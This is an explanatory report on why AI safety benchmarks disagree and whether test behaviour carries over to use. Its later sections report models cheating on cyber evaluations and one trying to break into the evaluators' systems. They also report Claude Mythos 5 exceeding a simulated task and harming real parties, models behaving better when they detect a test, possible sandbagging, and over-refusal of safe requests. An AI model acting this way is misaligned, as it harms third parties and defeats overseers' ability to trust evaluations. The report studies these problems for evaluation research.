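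Greater knowledge can make a model look more biased in the fairness test from DecodingTrust. The model receives a description of a person, including race, gender, age and education, and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score is based on how much the rate of high-income predictions differs between groups.

Suppose that 30% of the men and 12% of the women in the test data earn more than $50,000. A model that predicts every income correctly has an 18-point gap between men and women, while a model that answers "no" for everyone has no gap and therefore a perfect fairness score. The relabelling statistic for moving this test from bias to knowledge was 0.14, and models that did better on knowledge tests tended to do worse on this test.

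The accurate model may or may not be unfair, depending on how it is used. Repeating a real income gap is correct when the model is estimating statistics but harmful when it is deciding whom to interview. The test does not separate these cases. Averaging its score with the BBQ score would not help, because greater ability tends to raise one and lower the other.

### Over-refusal as a contrasting case

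Over-refusal means rejecting a safe request, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, because it resembles a harmful one. Desai and colleagues used the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench to check that their method does not classify every safety test as a measure of ability. The relabelling statistics for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension were all between −0.62 and −0.52, so OR-Bench clearly belongs with the other over-refusal tests.

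However, there were only two other over-refusal tests, and both used the same format and judge as OR-Bench. The result rules out general ability as the main explanation for OR-Bench's ranking, but it doesn't rule out the shared format and judge.

Refusal and over-refusal scores had an average correlation of −0.42 when higher meant better on both. A model that refuses everything gets full marks for refusing harmful requests and none for answering safe ones. The scores could therefore reflect a single trait, caution, that helps on one test and hurts on the other. The large figure for this pair in the analysis of individual answers does not rule this out, because the one-trait version of that analysis allows only for a trait that helps on both tests. The two scores are useful to a buyer together, since a good model has to do well on both.

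### What benchmark papers leave undefined

These checks depend on knowing what a benchmark should agree with, but the review by Bean and colleagues found that many benchmark papers don't define the property they are meant to measure, or use a contested definition. Benchmarks for alignment (whether a system acts as people intend) often used disputed terms such as "harmlessness".

Even a clear definition may cover several abilities. In 61.2% of the papers, the property being measured was a composite, such as "agentic capabilities" that include recognising what a user wants and producing output in a set structure. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately and testing skills that could distort the result. If a benchmark requires a difficult output format, for example, the evaluator should separately measure how well the model handles that format.

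How benchmark makers choose items can affect whether two tests of the same property agree. Only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling from a defined set of tasks, even in part. If two teams sample different parts of a property, their rankings may differ even though both tests are sound. And 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from existing ones, so two tests may agree partly because they share questions.

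Few of the reviewed papers gave readers enough information to tell whether a benchmark measures more than general ability. Only 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for similar properties, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Without these estimates or tests, readers often cannot tell whether two benchmarks rank a pair of models differently because of chance. The review covers papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks released by companies.

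### When a correlation with ability is not a fault

A property that improves with ability can still be important. A hospital needs a model that does not repeat medical myths, even if more capable models repeat fewer of them. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve. That is sensible advice for researchers, but a buyer choosing between today's models still needs to know how they perform.

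Even when the correlation is strong, models of similar ability can differ in safety. At a correlation of 0.8, ability accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in safety ranks. Among 26 models, a typical model's safety rank would be four or five places from the one its ability predicts. Some of that difference is measurement error, but some may come from better safety training.

Evaluators could separate the two contributions in the same way that effective robustness separates robustness from ordinary accuracy:

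adjusted safety = safety score − score predicted from general ability.

Suppose general ability predicts truthfulness scores of 70 and 85 for two models, and they actually score 78 and 86. Subtracting the predicted scores gives adjusted scores of +8 and +1. Researchers need the adjusted scores to see that the first developer has done more for truthfulness than ability alone would explain. The second model is still more truthful, so buyers need the original scores.

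Some safety properties probably improve with ability. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. It excludes runs that failed to execute, so an agent does not look safe merely because it could not act. Models that followed instructions better were generally safer, although open-weight models still acted on unchecked assumptions. Understanding a task is part of doing it safely, so scores on a valid safety test should correlate somewhat with ability.

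Other properties are less closely tied to general ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise says is true. Across 27 models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the computing power used in training, but larger models were no less prone to lying under pressure. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak link between general ability and agents' tendency to take dangerous actions. A benchmark can therefore measure a safety property separately from ability if its makers design it that way.

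The correlation also depends on which models the evaluator tests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, one such correlation went from −0.45 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40. Safety measures can also remove an existing correlation. When Desai and colleagues ran WMDP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and refusals counted as wrong answers. A capable model can therefore get a good safety score on WMDP even if it has the dangerous knowledge.

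### Why weak agreement may be legitimate

Low correlations between tests of the same concept may mean that the concept has several sides. Desai and colleagues compare this with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It combines five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not rise and fall together. A low correlation between two of them would not make either a bad measure. Similarly, a model could treat men and women equally in loan decisions and still write stereotyped stories, so two sound bias tests could rank it differently.

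Random error also weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations each benchmark would have with a repeat of itself. If both are 0.7, two tests of exactly the same property will have a correlation of only 0.7. Error alone is unlikely to explain correlations near zero, though, unless at least one of the tests barely agrees with itself.

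Safety tests conflict with each other in both older and newer models. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and those released from then on. The gap in agreement between ability and safety concepts was 0.21 for the older models and 0.38 for the newer ones. The newest models they tested are still behind today's leading systems.

If benchmarks disagree because they test different aspects of a concept, a single label such as "bias" is too broad, and benchmark makers should name the aspect they test. They should also state before testing which benchmarks theirs should agree with. Otherwise they can explain away any result. They can attribute a high correlation with general ability to real improvement, and a low correlation with similar benchmarks to the complexity of the concept. Desai and colleagues have published the models' answers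 and scores, so the makers of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and check their prediction at fairly low cost.

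## Why benchmarks for the same property rank systems differently

Desai and colleagues studied 56 safety benchmarks and found that those with the same label often rank the same models differently. The cause may be the tasks, the scorer, the metric or the choice of systems to compare. Researchers can find out which by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

| Possible cause | How to isolate it |
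|---|---|
| Tasks | Give the same systems different tasks, with the same scorer and metric |
| Scorer | Have different scorers mark the same answers |
| Metric | Calculate different metrics from the same marks |
| Sample of systems | Recalculate the correlation for different groups of systems |

### One set of answers and five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the effect of the scorer from that of the prompts. They used five benchmarks of harmful requests, all with categories based on the usage policies of major AI providers. They paired each benchmark's prompts with each benchmark's scorer and tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same answers.

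The table gives the average results for the prompts from one of the benchmarks, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer to the request | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | A reply that does not refuse and is specific and convincing | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | A reply that raises an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | A score of at least 4 out of 5 for complying against policy | 0.29 |
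| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.12 |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked almost everything unsafe, regardless of the prompts it was paired with. Its results barely distinguished the models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared rankings. Results from the other four scorers still differed by a factor of almost four.

Model rankings change when scorers disagree about particular styles of reply, but not necessarily when one scorer is stricter, since doubling every model's unsafe rate would leave the order the same. For example, one model might refuse a request but explain the topic, while another complies in vague terms. A scorer that looks for ethical concerns may flag the first reply, and one that looks for specific details may flag neither. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found many such borderline cases among the prompts with the most disagreement, including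 questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information.

Changing the scorer altered the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did for eight of the 13 models. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. Because eight of 13 is a small majority, this is weak evidence that scorers matter more than prompts.

Models in the middle of the ranking moved the most. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. A model trained further on financial text moved across nine of the 13 positions. Some of this is expected, because a model at either end can move in only one direction and models with similar scores swap places easily. But it still matters to buyers, who often choose between models in the middle after ruling out the obviously unsafe ones.

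### Fraud, privacy and hate

Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked convergence and discrimination for each category, using rank correlations.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
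| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The benchmarks agreed well on fraud, but this does not show that they measure something specific to fraud. Within a benchmark, the fraud ranking matched the rankings for other harms almost as closely as it matched the fraud rankings from other benchmarks. A general tendency to comply with harmful requests could explain both patterns, especially as the sample included models altered to comply.

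That willingness should have produced agreement on privacy and hate too, so the low figures for those two categories are more informative. The benchmarks seem to define these harms differently. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by label, and two sets of "privacy" prompts may contain different kinds of requests.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

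The five scorers differ in several ways at once, including the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for an unsafe reply. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) changed only the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' replies to 400 HarmBench requests, using 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm.

The measured share of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from paraphrasing the judge's instructions. For example, instructions that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" usually led to higher rates than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

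DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 sets of instructions, but the order of models with closer rates changed. For example, GLM-5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some wordings and less safe under others. The instructions mattered most for copyright, where the overall rate varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the total and for which it is often debatable whether a reply is harmful.

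Zhang's study shows that reproducing a score takes more than knowing which judge model was used. Zhang had no human marks to compare with, so the study does not establish which instructions are best.

### How always answering "unsafe" can beat real models

Even when everyone agrees on the marks, the choice of metric can change the ranking. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, gives an example from R-Judge. This benchmark shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each one is safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines two quantities:

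precision = share of the records called unsafe that really are unsafe,

recall = share of the unsafe records that the model calls unsafe,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a share b of the records is unsafe, and a program answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. A share b of the records it flags really is unsafe, so its precision is b. Its score is therefore

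F1 = 2b / (1 + b).

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the same program would score 0.95, so F1 scores from benchmarks with different shares of unsafe records are not comparable.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records that a model identifies correctly. In the table, the recall figures for the two models and the F1 score for Llama 3.1 8B are calculated from the other published results.

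| | Safe records recognised | Unsafe records recognised | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always answers "unsafe" | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | about 100% | 0.52 | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 97% | about 55% | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini have about the same F1 score. However, Llama 3.1 8B flags almost every record as unsafe, while o3-mini rarely flags safe records but misses almost half of the unsafe ones.

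Wang and colleagues point out that all five models that score below the program on F1 can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Claude 3 Haiku barely can, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51 (chance is 0.5), but GPT-4.1 nano reaches 0.59.

The metric also affects whether R-Judge appears to measure general ability. Across 20 models, the rank correlation between R-Judge and MMLU scores was 0.76 using F1 and 0.71 using balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 using the share of safe records correctly identified as safe.

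### Invalid answers as part of the metric

A metric also needs a rule for answers that the scorer cannot use. InjecAgent tests how well agents resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output. Some models often reply in an invalid format, and the evaluator can leave these replies out, count them as safe or count them as successful attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that each model resists under each rule.

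| Model | Invalid replies left out | Counted as safe | Counted as successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 73.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 71.3% | 70.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid reply to only 116 of the 300 items, so its score depends mostly on the rule for scoring invalid replies. It beats Gemini 2.5 Flash if invalid replies count as safe and falls far behind under the other two rules. Wang and colleagues report the scores under all three rules, so readers can see the difference. An agent whose output fails to run may do no harm today, but it could become dangerous if its developer fixed the formatting.

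### How a correlation of −0.64 disappeared

Two benchmarks can appear related because of which systems were sampled. Wang and colleagues compared the share of safe records that models recognised as safe on R-Judge with their safety scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Among seven models, the rank correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off in which models that avoid harmful tasks also label safe records as unsafe. However, the correlation was +0.02 among 18 models.

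Small samples often produce such results. If two benchmarks are unrelated, the standard deviation of their rank correlation is

1 / √(number of models − 1),

or 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. With seven models, chance alone gives a correlation at least as strong as 0.64, in one direction or the other, about 14% of the time. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in size.

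The published scores include two separate groups of seven that support opposite conclusions. These groups were hand-picked to show how much the selection can matter.

| Group 1 | AgentHarm | R-Judge | Group 2 | AgentHarm | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.04 | o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.81 | 0.40 | Nova Lite | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.11 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.92 |
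| Nova Pro | 0.75 | 0.64 | DeepSeek V3 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.51 | 0.76 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.79 | GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.35 | 0.80 | Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The rank correlation is −0.96 in group 1 and +0.89 in group 2. A researcher with data from only one group would confidently draw a wrong conclusion about models in general.

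Even 18 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Leaving out one developer's models gave a correlation between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer. Models from the same developer tend to share training methods, so 18 models from eight developers provide less evidence than 18 unrelated models would.

### Four agent-safety benchmarks and 12 models

Benchmarks can also rank systems differently because their tasks test different behaviour. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and two other benchmarks. AgentDojo, like InjecAgent, tests resistance to hidden instructions. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules or ethical constraints when under pressure to reach a target. The table gives the published unsafe rates for five of the models.

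| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

To measure agreement among all four rankings at once, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. The calculation adds up each model's ranks across the benchmarks and measures how much these totals differ:

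W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. If all benchmarks agree, one model has a very low total and another a very high one, and W is 1. If they are unrelated, the totals are similar, and W for four benchmarks averages 0.25. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results, and concluded that the rankings were no more alike than random ones.

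This conclusion is less secure than it looks. InjecAgent hardly ranks these models, because 10 of the 11 had an unsafe rate of 0%. The AgentDojo results are also hard to reconcile with other research. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.5% or 12.5% of cases, depending on the harness, in tests that included legal work. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) ran AgentDojo's usual attacks on newer models and found success rates of at most 2.2% on the first try.

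Li and colleagues argue that the 100% attack success rates reflect real vulnerability, because capable agents follow every instruction they find and the ranking was similar across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But the ranking would be just as consistent if the scale were reversed. They calculated the attack success rate as 1 minus a "security" score, so if that score already counted successful attacks, a rate of 100% would mean that no attack succeeded.

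The published data do not settle the matter, but it greatly affects W. Recalculating W from the rounded scores, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to about 0.56, which would be moderate agreement.

Some rankings also differ between benchmarks other than AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same unsafe rate on AgentHarm, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was almost four times Claude Opus 4.6's on ODCV-Bench. AgentHarm tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, while ODCV-Bench tests whether it keeps to the rules under pressure, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

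The attacker's goal can change the ranking even within one kind of test. *On Task, Off Track* compared hidden instructions that aimed for a harmful result with ones that aimed for an incorrect result. On language tasks, Claude Opus 5 was the most resistant model when the goal was harmful, with an attack success rate of 4.1%. When the goal was an incorrect result, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant at 9.6%, compared with 19.2% for Claude Opus 5.

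### How much of a safety score belongs to the model

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated how much of the variation in safety results comes from the model, the benchmark and the scaffold. It tested six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy. Each model answered both directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 results after exclusions.

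| Source of variation | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% | Scores are lower on some benchmarks than on others |
| Model and benchmark together | 1.9% | The gaps between models change from benchmark to benchmark |
| Model | 1.5% | Some models have higher scores overall |
| Scaffold and benchmark together | 1.5% | A scaffold helps on one benchmark and hurts on another |
| Model and scaffold together | 0.5% | A scaffold helps one model and hurts another |
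| Scaffold | 0.5% | Some scaffolds lower scores overall |
| Everything else | 77.6% | Mainly differences between individual answers |

Each answer counts as either safe or unsafe, so individual results vary a lot even when the averages are stable. The largest share, 77.6%, therefore does not mean that the results are mostly noise.

Differences between models that hold across all four benchmarks account for 1.5% of the variation, less than the 1.9% from differences that depend on the benchmark. These two shares matter most for rankings. The 15.1% for benchmarks does not by itself indicate disagreement about rankings, because if every model lost 40 points on the sycophancy test, this share would rise but the order would stay the same.

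Generalizability theory, which researchers developed for tests of human behaviour, turns such results into a forecast. It asks how well the models' average scores would hold up if the evaluator replaced the benchmarks and scaffolds with others of the same kind. In this design, the coefficient is

G = V(m) / [V(m) + V(mb)/B + V(ms)/S + V(mbs)/(B × S)],

where V(m) is the variance between models that holds across conditions, and B and S are the numbers of benchmarks and scaffolds. V(mb) and V(ms) are the variances that depend on the combination of model and benchmark, and of model and scaffold. V(mbs) covers the combination of all three and any remaining error. A G of 1 means that the differences between models would fully carry over, and 0 means that they would tell the evaluator nothing about the next set of benchmarks.

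Gringras estimated G at 0.25. V(mb) made up about 59% of the random variance, so adding benchmarks should raise G more than adding scaffolds. The forecast G for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds was 0.51. Both estimates roughly fit the rule G = B / (B + 12), where B is the number of benchmarks. Under that rule, reaching a G of 0.8 would take about 48 benchmarks.

However, this estimate comes from only five models, because the sixth had no usable sycophancy results. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the average could be almost useless or quite dependable. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58. An earlier summary on Gringras's website gave G as 0.000, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the work as finding almost no generalizability. The current version does not support a claim that strong, though it does support Gringras's advice against approving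 a model based on one combined safety score.

Gringras also put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy questions, the share of good answers was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 was the best model in multiple-choice form, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the best in open-ended form. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the scorer.

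### Harmless and harmful disagreement

Disagreement between rankings is harmless when the benchmarks test different behaviour. For example, R-Judge tests whether a model recognises danger in someone else's actions, while AgentHarm tests the model's own actions.

Disagreement between benchmarks becomes harmful when people treat their scores as interchangeable. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Excluding invalid replies, the same model resisted only 32% of InjecAgent's attacks, the second-lowest share. A company that wanted an assistant to read customers' emails could choose this model for its high "agent safety" score and get one of the models most easily hijacked by an email.

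Benchmarks that test the same behaviour should agree, and some do. AgentHarm and jailbreak tests on StrongREJECT prompts both measure compliance with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to the jailbreaks. The interval around that estimate is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and the result covers only models that could complete AgentHarm's tool-based tasks.

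The privacy results are more troubling because the benchmarks use the same label and draw on similar policies. An evaluator can investigate the disagreement by marking both sets of answers with the same scorer. If the rankings then agree, the original scorers caused the disagreement. If they still differ, the prompts probably test different aspects of privacy.

### What a score can support when its protocol is published

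Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the full scoring set-up with every safety score. This includes the judge model and its version, its settings and instructions, any examples it receives, the threshold for counting a reply as unsafe, and evidence that the judge is accurate. Li and colleagues would add what the attacker and the agent can do, how often the system refuses harmless tasks, and how much results vary between runs.

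With these details, a score can support a specific claim. Broader claims need more evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model gave specific harmful details in 12% of its replies to these prompts | The score, the prompts and the full scoring set-up |
| Model A is safer than model B on this test | The same prompts, harness and scorer for both, and a margin of error for the difference |
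| Model A's lead does not depend on the scorer | The same result with other reasonable scorers |
| Model A handles privacy better than model B | Agreement between several privacy tests, or human review of disputed replies |
| Model A is the safer choice for a particular job | Separate tests of each behaviour that matters in that job |

Large differences between models are likely to remain when the scorer changes, as they did for the safest and least safe models in the study by Khan and Hadfield-Menell. A second scorer is worth the effort when comparing two models in the middle of a ranking, especially as it can mark answers the evaluator already has.

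Developers who publish their protocol can still choose a favourable one. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell argue that such rules often leave open what counts as valid evidence. A developer could try several scorers on the same replies and report only the lowest unsafe rate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend that developers choose the protocol before testing and disclose the alternatives they considered.

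## Whether behaviour in a test carries over to use

A published protocol shows how a system behaved in a test, but a buyer also needs to know how it will behave in use. The two can differ even when the scoring is accurate. The system may have seen the questions before, its developer may have tuned it to the test, or it may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

### Test items in the training data

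Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include benchmarks because many are published online. Researchers call this contamination, and it means a model can repeat an answer it has seen without being able to work it out.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI created this 500-task version of the coding benchmark in 2024. Each task describes a real bug from a public software project, and hidden tests check the model's repair.

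OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details it had not supplied. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task in some cases. Such knowledge can raise a model's score, as when one hidden test required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the software's developers had added that parameter at about that time.

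These probes show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't measure how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probes found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete repair.

### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it hardly distinguishes them any more. Faulty items can then account for many of the remaining failures. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that required details missing from the task description.

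That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A system that failed exactly those tasks would score 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. The best score had risen by only six points, or 30 tasks, in six months. GPT-5.2 alone solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so memory could explain a gain of that size just as well as skill. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

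### Tuning to the test and publishing the best result

A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score gradually fits the model to the benchmark, even if no test item enters the training data. Training on similar items has a stronger effect. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Training a model on data from the site more than doubled its win rate on a test with the same kind of prompts. People who ask other kinds of question may see little of that gain.

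Singh and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, by chance. New votes after the release would correct this error, but the published version would still be the one that best suited the site's voters.

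### Different conditions in use

Even an untouched test can mislead if its mix of tasks differs from real use. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 95% of simple requests and 60% of complicated ones. If 90% of the test requests are simple, it scores 91.5%. In a company where half the requests are simple, it will succeed on 77.5% of them overall.

An average over several places can hide differences between them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four areas, but more in Austin, one of the four. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports only 64 such crashes in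 driverless operation, so the Austin result may depend on very few crashes.

### Why test recognition matters more for trust than for skill

Test recognition occurs when a model identifies its situation as a test or a likely test. A model cannot fake solving a hard problem, because whether a program works does not depend on whether the model recognised the test while writing it. But it can behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety lab, warns that a model capable of deception may try to look harmless in tests and then act differently in use. Behaviour can also differ without a plan to deceive, because a model may have learned to be careful in situations that look like tests.

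If r is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, then

measured violation rate = r × v₁ + (1 − r) × v₀,

where v₁ is the violation rate when the model recognises a test and v₀ the rate when it does not. With r = 0.9, v₁ = 1% and v₀ = 10%, the evaluator measures 1.9%. Customers would see 10% if the model never suspected a test in ordinary use. More test runs would make the 1.9% more precise without bringing it any closer to 10%.

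A model can also pass a skill test by stealing an answer it cannot work out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that every frontier model it examined tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, The Decoder reports. When a configuration mistake made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. Evaluators can guard against this by protecting the answers, but they have no equivalent way to stop a model from behaving better in a test than it would in use.

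A model that recognises a test can do badly on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous skill. A skill score therefore shows that the model can do at least that well, provided it did not cheat. Passing a safety test shows that the model can behave well, but does not show that it will do so in use.

### The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Three sets of results from late 2026 are relevant to whether this model behaves differently in tests.

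AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated, and there is no matching figure for ordinary use. If the model wondered about tests just as often while working for customers, the thought alone could not make it behave differently in the two settings.

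Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring an effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) gives the shares of transcripts that reached this level:

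| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether recognising the test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is sound. The 43% counts affected choices, but an evaluator who wants to correct a safety score needs to know how far the violation rate changed.

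*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment in which models worked on a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after a line was added stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Claude Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%).

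This is the best evidence that the new model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested, but it comes from a single task and a single added line, which peralice chose as the most telling of the prompt changes in earlier work. The line was much more obvious than the clues in a normal test, and the model may have read it as a hint to follow the rules. The model may also have already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, in which case it would take the shortcut more than 34% of the time when it suspects nothing.

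None of these results covers the model's behaviour with real customers. They are good reason to give its clean safety results less weight, but they don't show how much less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

*OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) describes the same trend at OpenAI as at Anthropic. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of US models within months.

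### When a model wrongly thinks it is in a simulation

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks the situation isn't real. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

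In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

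XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognised that they were being tested. A test that the models recognise cannot settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour in it.

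### Private questions and double-blind tests

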